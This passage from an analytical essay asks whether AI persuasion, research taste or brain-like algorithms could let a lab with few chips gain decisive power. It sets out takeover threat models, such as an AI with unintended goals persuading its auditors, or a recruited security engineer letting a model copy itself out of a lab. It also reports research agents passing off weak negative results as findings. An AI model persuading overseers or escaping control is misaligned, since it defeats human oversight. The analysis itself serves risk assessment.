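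The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Without the limits, it wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from fitting more claims into the same conversation, and small models can also write quickly.

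That last step is an inference, since all the models in these experiments came from large American labs. *This House Debates AI* offers a limited comparison with an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, which won 51 percent of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Opus increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

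*The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023) predicted that language models of the current design were unlikely to write more persuasively than a skilled human, and noted that social scientists had been wrongly warning about "hyper persuasive" technologies for a century. Contrary to that prediction, AI now beats skilled humans in text conversations. But its lead is only five to eight points on a 100-point scale, which is far from being able to persuade anyone of anything.

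### The price of 100 million conversations

Suppose an actor wanted to hold one ten-minute conversation with each of 100 million people. The median conversation in the donation experiment lasted ten minutes and had five exchanges. At 294 words a reply, the model would write about 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens. It would also have to process its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply. If the instructions took 1,000 tokens and the person's messages were short, this would add about 10,000 tokens, for a total of about 12,000 per conversation.

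In AISI's hacking tests, Opus 4.6 cost about 85 cents per million tokens. At that price, a conversation would cost one cent and 100 million of them would cost $1 million. This estimate is probably too low, because developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and a long hacking attempt is likely to involve proportionally more reading than a conversation. Under a cautious assumption of $25 per million for all tokens, a conversation would cost 30 cents and 100 million would cost $30 million.

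At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million pays for 15 million hours on an H100, so about 21,000 H100s could run all the conversations within a month. That is less than 0.2 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and less than half as many chips as DeepSeek is estimated to have. Writing 12 candidates for each reply would nearly triple the bill, not counting the cost of scoring them. As with simultaneous hacking, finishing sooner requires more chips. Running all the conversations in one day would take about 625,000 H100s, more than a third of what OpenAI had.

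Paying people to talk to the model would cost more than running it. At £12 an hour, ten minutes of each person's time would cost £2, or £200 million in all, which is several times the cautious estimate for running the model. An actor could avoid that cost only if people talked to its model without being paid.

### From changed opinions to power

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

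Repeating the conversations every month would cost about $360 million a year at the cautious price estimate. But nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and people would have to agree to keep talking.

Opinions about policy may also be easier to change than votes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. A shift of that size could decide a close election if it lasted until polling day. But the winner would still face courts, opposition parties and other countries, so winning an election falls well short of a decisive advantage.

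Obedience would require people to act, and the evidence on whether AI can persuade them to act is mixed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause.

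The choice of method also affected people's actions less than their opinions. Eight strategies raised petition signing by 16 to 24 points, and packing the conversation with facts about the issue was the least effective. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to changing behaviour may be getting people to engage in the first place. Signing a petition is also easy and carries almost no risk, whereas helping someone seize power could lead to prison.

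The number of people persuaded depends on how many hear the message and how well it works. A persuader that is twice as effective but reaches a tenth as many people persuades a fifth as many. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive each message is. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will still consume little political news even if AI becomes widespread.

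Participants in the experiments were paid volunteers, so they were much easier to reach than the public. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Persuading 10 million voters with a chatbot would therefore cost roughly $500 million to $700 million. A large company or a state could afford that, but Chen and colleagues thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up. Their chatbots, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, so newer models would probably do better.

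Rivals can use AI as well, and a chatbot's lead over human debaters is useless against an opponent whose own chatbot is just as good. If the leader's model had ten times as much training compute as a rival's and was otherwise similar, its advantage would be only 1.6 points on the current trend. The leader might then lose to a rival that reached more people.

Control of platforms could matter more than compute or training. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so the companies that run them already have an audience. A social network can also block its competitors' bots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if everyone used the same few models to persuade, the developers of those models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models would argue for. But a developer that slanted its models' answers would have to hide this from its own staff,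 outside testers and millions of users with different views.

Compute matters for keeping such an audience, as DeepSeek's limited service for V4 Pro showed. But OpenAI's inference compute in 2025 was well under a tenth of the world's total, so even a very large audience doesn't require a dominant share of compute.

### A few people in the right positions

An actor seeking power might do better to persuade a few officials or employees than to try to shift mass opinion. For example, a security engineer could let a model copy itself out of a lab, and a minister could cancel an inspection. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend might persuade the people who audit them.

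Compute is hardly a constraint here. Six ten-minute conversations a day with each of 1,000 officials would cost about $1,800 a day at the cautious price. Getting the officials' attention is also less of a problem if they already use the system for their work.

The experiments are a poor guide to how well this would work because they measured average changes among strangers who had little at stake. AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, and officials usually know a lot about their own field. They also have colleagues to consult and strong reasons not to betray their employer. But a system that had given an official good advice for months might have earned more trust than a 14-minute conversation could. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which is worrying if auditors are no better.

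An actor needs only one insider, but every approach risks exposure. As an invented example, suppose each person has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to help and a 10 percent chance of reporting the approach. With 100 targets, at least one person would almost certainly agree, but at least one would almost certainly report it. With ten targets, the chance of gaining at least one helper without anyone reporting the approach is about 15 percent. A persuader therefore can't simply keep trying. It would improve its odds by being much more persuasive or by predicting who was likely to agree.

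A recruited insider could solve some of the problems that stop a hacker, such as getting malware across an air gap. Persuading a government could achieve far more. If a lab convinced American officials to give it control of its competitors' chips, it could go from a small share of compute to a dominant one. Persuasion would then be a way to acquire compute, and the lab might still need that compute to overpower everyone else.

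## Research taste: choosing better experiments instead of running more

A lab that can't get more chips could try to learn more from the chips it has. Labs find better training methods mostly by experiment, and many experiments find no improvement. A research team usually tries an idea in a tiny training run, repeats it in a small one if it seems to work, and uses only the ideas that did best in the lab's main model. Research taste is skill in choosing which experiments to run and in interpreting their results. A lab that learned as much from ten experiments as its rival learned from a hundred could keep up in research with a tenth of the experiment compute.

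Research taste is more likely than hacking or persuasion to offset a small share of chips, because it directly improves a lab's AI. Better taste can improve all of a lab's later models, including their hacking and persuasion, while a lab that leads in hacking still has to turn break-ins into chips or power.

### How the AI Futures Project models taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, describe research taste as "basically how fast you learn from experiments". They wrote the forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They divide AI research into implementing experiments, which is mostly coding and monitoring, and selecting them, which takes taste. They expect AI to automate implementation first, because code is easier to check and there is more of it to learn from.

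Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a "superhuman coder" that does a lab's coding about 100 times as fast, and guess that research would go only 5 times as fast. The lab would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to decide what to try next. Much of the fivefold gain would come from wasting less compute, for example by finding bugs before a run starts or stopping a run once its result is clear.

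They see much more room for improvement in research taste. They asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first company would do research 6.25 times as fast, with better choice of experiments alone contributing a factor of 3.25.

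The forecast extends this gap beyond the human range. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human's judgement but works faster and in many copies, and speeds up research 25-fold. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Each gap is a factor of 3.25, so two multiply to about 10, and this system would speed up research about 250-fold. It would need about a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress as the superhuman AI researcher.

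Kokotajlo and Lifland think the eventual limit on research taste is at least 1,000 times above the best humans, because they see no sign of returns levelling off among top researchers. They call some of this reasoning highly speculative. The key factor of 3.25 comes from guesses by only eight people, who may have overrated colleagues whose experiments happened to work.

In the project's revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI automates coding first and research taste next, after which it improves itself without human researchers. By then, better coding adds less and less, because the lab doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments it could write. Progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity". Some of their simulations go from automated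 research to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at almost everything) within months. In others, progress stalls until the lab gets more compute.

### A formula for research

Economists often describe research with a constant-elasticity production function. Let C be experiment compute and L be thinking labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. The research output R, which is the rate at which a lab improves its algorithms, is then

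R = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight *a* sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of compute with enough labour, but if σ is below 1, compute limits the lab's output however much labour it adds.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

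R = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L).

A large lab with C = 1 and L = 1 has an output of 1. Giving it unlimited labour removes the second term, which only doubles its output. A small lab with C = 0.1 and L = 1 has an output of 0.18. Unlimited labour raises that only to 0.2, a fifth of the large lab's output with L = 1.

Better taste multiplies the compute term, C. If the small lab learns ten times as much from each experiment, its C of 0.1 is equivalent to 1, and with L = 1 its output equals the large lab's. Smaller advantages in taste raise output less than proportionally. With the survey's factor of 3.25, the small lab would have about half the large lab's output.

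Unlimited labour is also a generous assumption for a lab with few chips, because automated researchers run on inference compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 5 percent of a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher. A lab with a tenth of the chips could run 20,000 with the same share. If both C and L fall to a tenth, so does R. Good judgement is easier to spread, since every copy of a model has it. But a lab can also use inference compute to improve its judgement somewhat, by having many copies criticise each plan before it runs an experiment.

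Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates favor the small lab more than the formula does. They guess, based partly on informal polls, that frontier researchers with a tenth of the compute would still work at 40 percent of their current speed. They also assume that better selection multiplies a lab's entire research output, because experiments that are twice as valuable teach the lab twice as much in the same time. On these assumptions, a lab with a tenth of the compute and 3.25 times the taste would progress 1.3 times as fast as its rival. Under the formula, it would progress about half as fast, so the result depends heavily on how tightly compute limits research.

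### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Most of the argument about this limit concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that past returns to AI research may be high enough to sustain one. They conclude that labs could work around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the compute needed for large experiments.

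Another Forethought paper, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates the size of the explosion once AI has fully automated AI research. They give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's account of Davidson's work, three years of progress is equivalent to a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. That increase is far larger than the gap in chips between any two leading labs, so a lab that went through such an explosion alone could overtake a rival with many times its compute. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in its specific numbers.

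Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expect much less. The disagreement is partly about r, the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after allowing for experiment compute and data. Even if r started higher, they expect it to fall after an efficiency gain of less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4, and report that Davidson's latest estimate was 1.2. They think Davidson's estimate is too low because it mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to reproduce old abilities, which could miss abilities that older algorithms would never have reached with any amount of compute.

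How strongly compute limits these gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson plots the production function with ρ = −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. Compute still sets a ceiling at that value, but the ceiling is 32 times the starting output instead of twice. A lab that starts with plenty of chips and too few researchers can also raise its output a lot before it reaches any ceiling, so even a low elasticity doesn't prove that automation would achieve little.

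*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If the labs bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, that would suggest compute can replace labour. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above the level at which compute stops being a hard limit.

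Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An experiment close to the size of the best models needs more compute as those models grow, so a lab's supply of such experiments is its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra thinking would add nothing without more large experiments.

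So the same 27 observations are consistent with compute being either easy to replace or irreplaceable. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data. They concede that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

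The table applies each elasticity to the formula with equal weights. The last column shows how much labour a lab with a tenth of the compute would need to match a rival with C = L = 1.

| Elasticity | Source | Highest output with C = 1 | Highest output with C = 0.1 | Labour needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments | 1 | 0.1 | impossible |
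| 0.5 | worked example | 2 | 0.2 | impossible |
| 0.83 | Davidson's plot | 32 | 3.2 | 81 times as much |
| 1 | borderline case | no limit | no limit | 10 times as much |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting raw compute | no limit | no limit | 2.5 times as much |

Tenfold taste, meaning that the small lab learns ten times as much from each experiment, would close the gap in every row, because it raises the lab's effective C to 1 and makes the two labs identical. The dispute over σ, which is about whether more thinking can replace experiments, therefore matters less for a lab with that much taste.

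A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two ways in which better AI speeds up research: it does more research work per chip, and it leaves fewer research tasks that only people can do. Because research tasks complement one another, those left to people slow down all the others, and taste could easily be among the last to be automated. But the model by design omits limits on training and experiment compute, so it can't settle the argument about chips.

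### Small experiments and large models

Research taste helps less if small experiments don't show what works in large models. A method can look good in a small training run and fail in a large one, or look useless until the model is big enough. In that case, good judgement couldn't make up for a lab's shortage of chips, because the lab couldn't run the large experiments it needed to learn from.

Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version as a factor x, the benefit of learning from experiments smaller than the frontier model. If researchers can predict results accurately from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold x constant, but a person or an AI system with better taste might raise it by recognising which results from small experiments will hold up at full size.

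There is some evidence against relying on this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others of the algorithms that labs use in the first, largest stage of training. The study found that algorithmic progress had improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Over three years, that compounds to about a 16-fold gain for the largest models and just over threefold for the small ones.

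Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which the lab needs more compute to benefit from them. With excellent algorithms, a lab with T = 1 gets a capability of 1 and a lab with T = 0.1 gets 0.01. The small lab ends up a hundred times worse off with a tenth of the compute, however good its taste.

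But labs may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab facing a lasting shortage of compute would have reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as academic groups already do. It would also be training smaller models than its rival, so an experiment at the full size of its own models would take less compute. If a lab has a tenth of its rival's research compute and trains its best model with a tenth of the compute, both labs can run the same number of experiments near the size of their own best models. The smaller lab would learn from these experiments how to build the best small model, which might still be worse than the rival's large one.

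### What AI research agents could do in 2026

The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI had become very good at running experiments but was still unreliable at deciding which ones to run.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this most directly. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agents couldn't find the answers online. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model, and separate computing credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

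The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

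Most of these are failures of taste, especially failing to choose a test that could answer the question or to notice when an approach had failed. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Stronger models have come out since.

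Anthropic got a better result on a narrower task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it compared research decisions by its models with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The two findings are compatible because an agent can often make a better single decision than a researcher and still fail over six days, when it has to remember the project's aim and recognise its own earlier mistakes.

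OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed published account of how a leading lab uses agents. It reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The company said it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even so, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

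Agents wrote code, fixed technical problems and monitored training runs, but very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. That alone is weak evidence about taste, since a good decision about what to try next can fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It adds that compute limits progress and may do so more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's stock of compute had also grown, so the record can't be credited entirely to the agents.

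Cunningham and colleagues used data of this kind to ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiplied three quantities:

1. The return to research, which they put at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year.
2. The rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they didn't know.
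3. The response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

For acceleration to sustain itself, the product must be above 1, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point. They think even this is probably too high, because it relies on self-reports and because labour is only one of the inputs to research. They also expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve. By this calculation, the feedback loop was too weak in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration,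 but it could become strong enough fairly soon.

Better performance on easily measured tasks might not be enough to sustain progress. METR, Cunningham's employer, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on each run. Human improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. Some parts of training can also only be improved so much. If the code that runs a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double the speed. An AI system that is good at this kind of optimisation but poor at finding new directions could cause a burst of progress that soon fades.

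None of these studies compares a lab with few chips and good taste against one with many chips and poor taste, which would be the most useful evidence here. Their results suggest that it is unlikely any lab had gained a large advantage in taste from its AI by the autumn of 2026. Differences in taste between labs probably still came mostly from their people.

### Catching up is not the same as overtaking

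A lab with less compute than its rival is still behind if it only matches the rival's research output, because R measures how fast its algorithms improve and it also needs compute to train its models. With a tenth of the compute and equally good algorithms, its models would be about ten months behind, by the lag formula. To get ahead, it has to do research faster than its rival for long enough that its more efficient algorithms outweigh the difference in chips.

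Suppose the rival's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the small lab's improve k times as fast and remain secret. After t years the small lab's algorithms are 3^((k − 1)t) times as efficient as the rival's. If it has a fraction s of the rival's compute, it draws level after

t = ln(1/s) / ((k − 1) × ln 3).

| Research speed relative to the rival | Time to draw level with a quarter of the compute | With a tenth |
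|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15 months | 25 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 13 months |
| 5 times | 4 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 2 months | 3 months |

These speeds require differences in taste well beyond those that Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends reported. If both labs have plenty of labour and the elasticity is 0.5, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs 30 times its rival's taste to go three times as fast as its rival. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's more favourable assumptions, it needs 7.5 times. Either way, the lab would have to keep this advantage for more than a year to catch up.

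Keeping it that long would be difficult. Researchers with good taste can change jobs, and Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI companies pay their top researchers very large sums. A rival rich enough to buy more chips can probably also outbid a small lab for its researchers, and DeepSeek has already lost some to wealthier companies. Taste may also depend partly on compute, since researchers develop judgement by seeing how experiments turn out.

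If the research taste is in an AI model, the lab can keep it from rivals by using the model only for its own research. But then it can't earn money from the model to pay for more chips. If it sells access, rivals can use the model to plan their own experiments and perhaps train their models on its answers. Published discoveries spread too, which is partly why Anthropic regards better algorithms as a multiplier of compute.

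Once the rival has equally good taste, it can apply that taste to a larger base. In the formula with plentiful labour, tenfold taste gives the small lab an output of 2 and the large lab an output of 20. The rival could then close the gap in algorithms much faster than the small lab opened it. The lab that worked three times as fast took 13 months to draw level. If the rival matched its taste but had to rediscover all its methods, the rival would catch up in about a month under the formula, or in about six months under Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumptions. Diminishing returns and training time would slow this down, but the larger lab would be faster from then on.

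A small lab has the best chance against a rival with more chips if its lead compounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI that helps build smarter AI could let a lab turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that an acceleration could turn small gaps in technical skill into large gaps in power. If better research taste helped a lab build models with even better taste, the lab might improve too quickly for its rival to catch up, even with the extra chips.

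But that lab would also have fewer chips for its own explosion. If a tenth of the compute slows an isolated lab about sixfold, as the LessWrong analysis estimated, a head start of a few months wouldn't be enough. The small lab's taste would have to be enough better than its rival's to also make up for this slowdown, and would have to stay that much better throughout.

Taste matters more in a race between labs of similar size. With two thirds of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic would have needed to learn only 1.5 times as much from each experiment to match OpenAI's research output. That gap is well within the range of differences that Kokotajlo and Lifland's friends reported among researchers at a single company. Better taste could plausibly decide which of the few largest labs reaches a critical capability first.

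## Whether a far more efficient kind of AI would make compute share irrelevant

Better taste might let a lab get by with a tenth of its rival's compute. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a much bigger jump in efficiency. In two 2025 posts on "foom and doom" (foom is slang for a sudden leap to far superhuman ability), he argued that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that a different, brain-like one has yet to be discovered. He guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person could then be trained and run on about one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and no group could keep the others out, however large its share of the world's chips.

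Byrnes sets a high bar for human-level AI. His example is a system that writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He doubts that language models will ever do this, whatever their developers add to them. He thinks the new algorithm is probably 5 to 25 years away.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes bases his case on the human brain, since he has no working algorithm to show. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He infers that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and simulations based on those theories have no practical use. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

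Byrnes also thinks it must be fairly simple. People have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. They invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design, which has hardly changed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, whereas Byrnes expects that a developer who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would have to collect restaurant owners' emails or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in.

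This is good evidence that an efficient general learner is possible, but weaker evidence that it would run well on graphics chips or be easy to find, since a short program can be very hard to discover. Some of Byrnes's readers also doubt that the cortex is what sets the brain apart from current models. One thinks the cortex does roughly what those models do, perhaps more efficiently, and that the important differences are in older parts of the brain.

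### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar idea in late-2008 blog posts that became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a small team could build a system that improved itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. He also expected it to need little hardware. He has since said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though that might take them a hundred years or a thousand.

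Hanson replied with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

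Hanson also said that a winner gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when competitors can see and copy one another's work. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the lead also depends on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why humans took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky about the sudden jump but doesn't think it requires self-improvement. He expects that once someone understands the brain's algorithm, a few more steps will produce an AI far beyond any human. In his view, an AI good enough to redesign itself would already have made most of the jump.

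Recent research on language models partly supports both sides. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small-scale tests, the key innovations of those years accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the total to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So a few big ideas did matter more than thousands of small ones, as Byrnes would expect, but developers with the most compute gained the most from them.

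### What a lifetime of learning costs

The hardware estimate in Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from Joe Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on how much computation would match the brain's. As Byrnes describes it, Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) by how often a signal crosses each one (0.1 to 1 times a second) and by an assumed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

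Byrnes considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. He thinks the lower counts of synapses and signals are more accurate, and that copying what the brain computes takes far less work than simulating its cells. He compares this difference to emulating old video games. One programmer struggled to get a perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz console, to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although rougher emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines.

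A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post estimated that the brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a human lifetime of learning. Over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, that is 3 × 10^14 operations per second. The commenter estimated that computing the lifetime total would cost roughly $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

For comparison, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly in 2022. Labs rarely publish such figures now, so the table uses an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for a current frontier run. A tenth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that many in three months, assuming that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 a second in practice. The estimate could be too high, since Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) found that most companies were still not deploying models trained with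 much more compute than GPT-4.

| Operations per second in the brain | Thirty years of learning | Cost at $2 per H100-hour | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10^22 | $14,000 | 1/50,000 |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10^23 | $140,000 | 1/5,000 |
| 3 × 10^14 (the commenter's figure) | 3 × 10^23 | $420,000 | 1/1,700 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10^26 | $140 million | 1/5 |

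The commenter's price is about half the one in the table, which is close enough for an estimate this rough.

Expecting to train on a single gaming card looks too optimistic, even on Byrnes's own numbers. His upper bound for training is 10^23 operations. He puts the speed of the card he chose, Nvidia's RTX 4090, at 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, so it would need almost 40 years to do that many. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* says the card can reach up to 10^15 on some kinds of work, but even then it would need about three years. Byrnes guesses that one card might manage the training in "many months", which would require training to take fewer operations than his upper bound. He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and to finish in a couple of weeks.

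This hardly matters for compute share. Even the run at the top of Carlsmith's range would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of the world's compute. Someone with an algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain could train it without anything close to a dominant share. The estimate doesn't include the compute needed to discover the algorithm.

### Memory as a limit

Jacob Cannell, who has worked on both neuroscience and graphics programming, thinks Byrnes's estimate leaves out data movement. A graphics card reaches top speed only when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, as the commenter who gave the higher figure for the RTX 4090 also noted, whereas the brain's signals are sparse and scattered. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes. A high-end chip holds 100 gigabytes, so it would take about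 100 chips just to store the brain's contents. He estimates that training a human-level system would take the equivalent of 10^24 to 10^26 operations on graphics chips. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* likewise treats communication as a separate part of the cost of human-level hardware, one that estimates based on arithmetic alone leave out.

Byrnes replies that most synapses are there to calculate, and that an adult brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of useful information. An RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second. He later raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books almost word for word. 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory Byrnes had assumed, but he kept his 75 percent confidence that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI.

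Cannell may well be right about the gaming PC. But a small company could still afford to run an AI that needed 1,000 chips.

### Whether weaker versions would appear first

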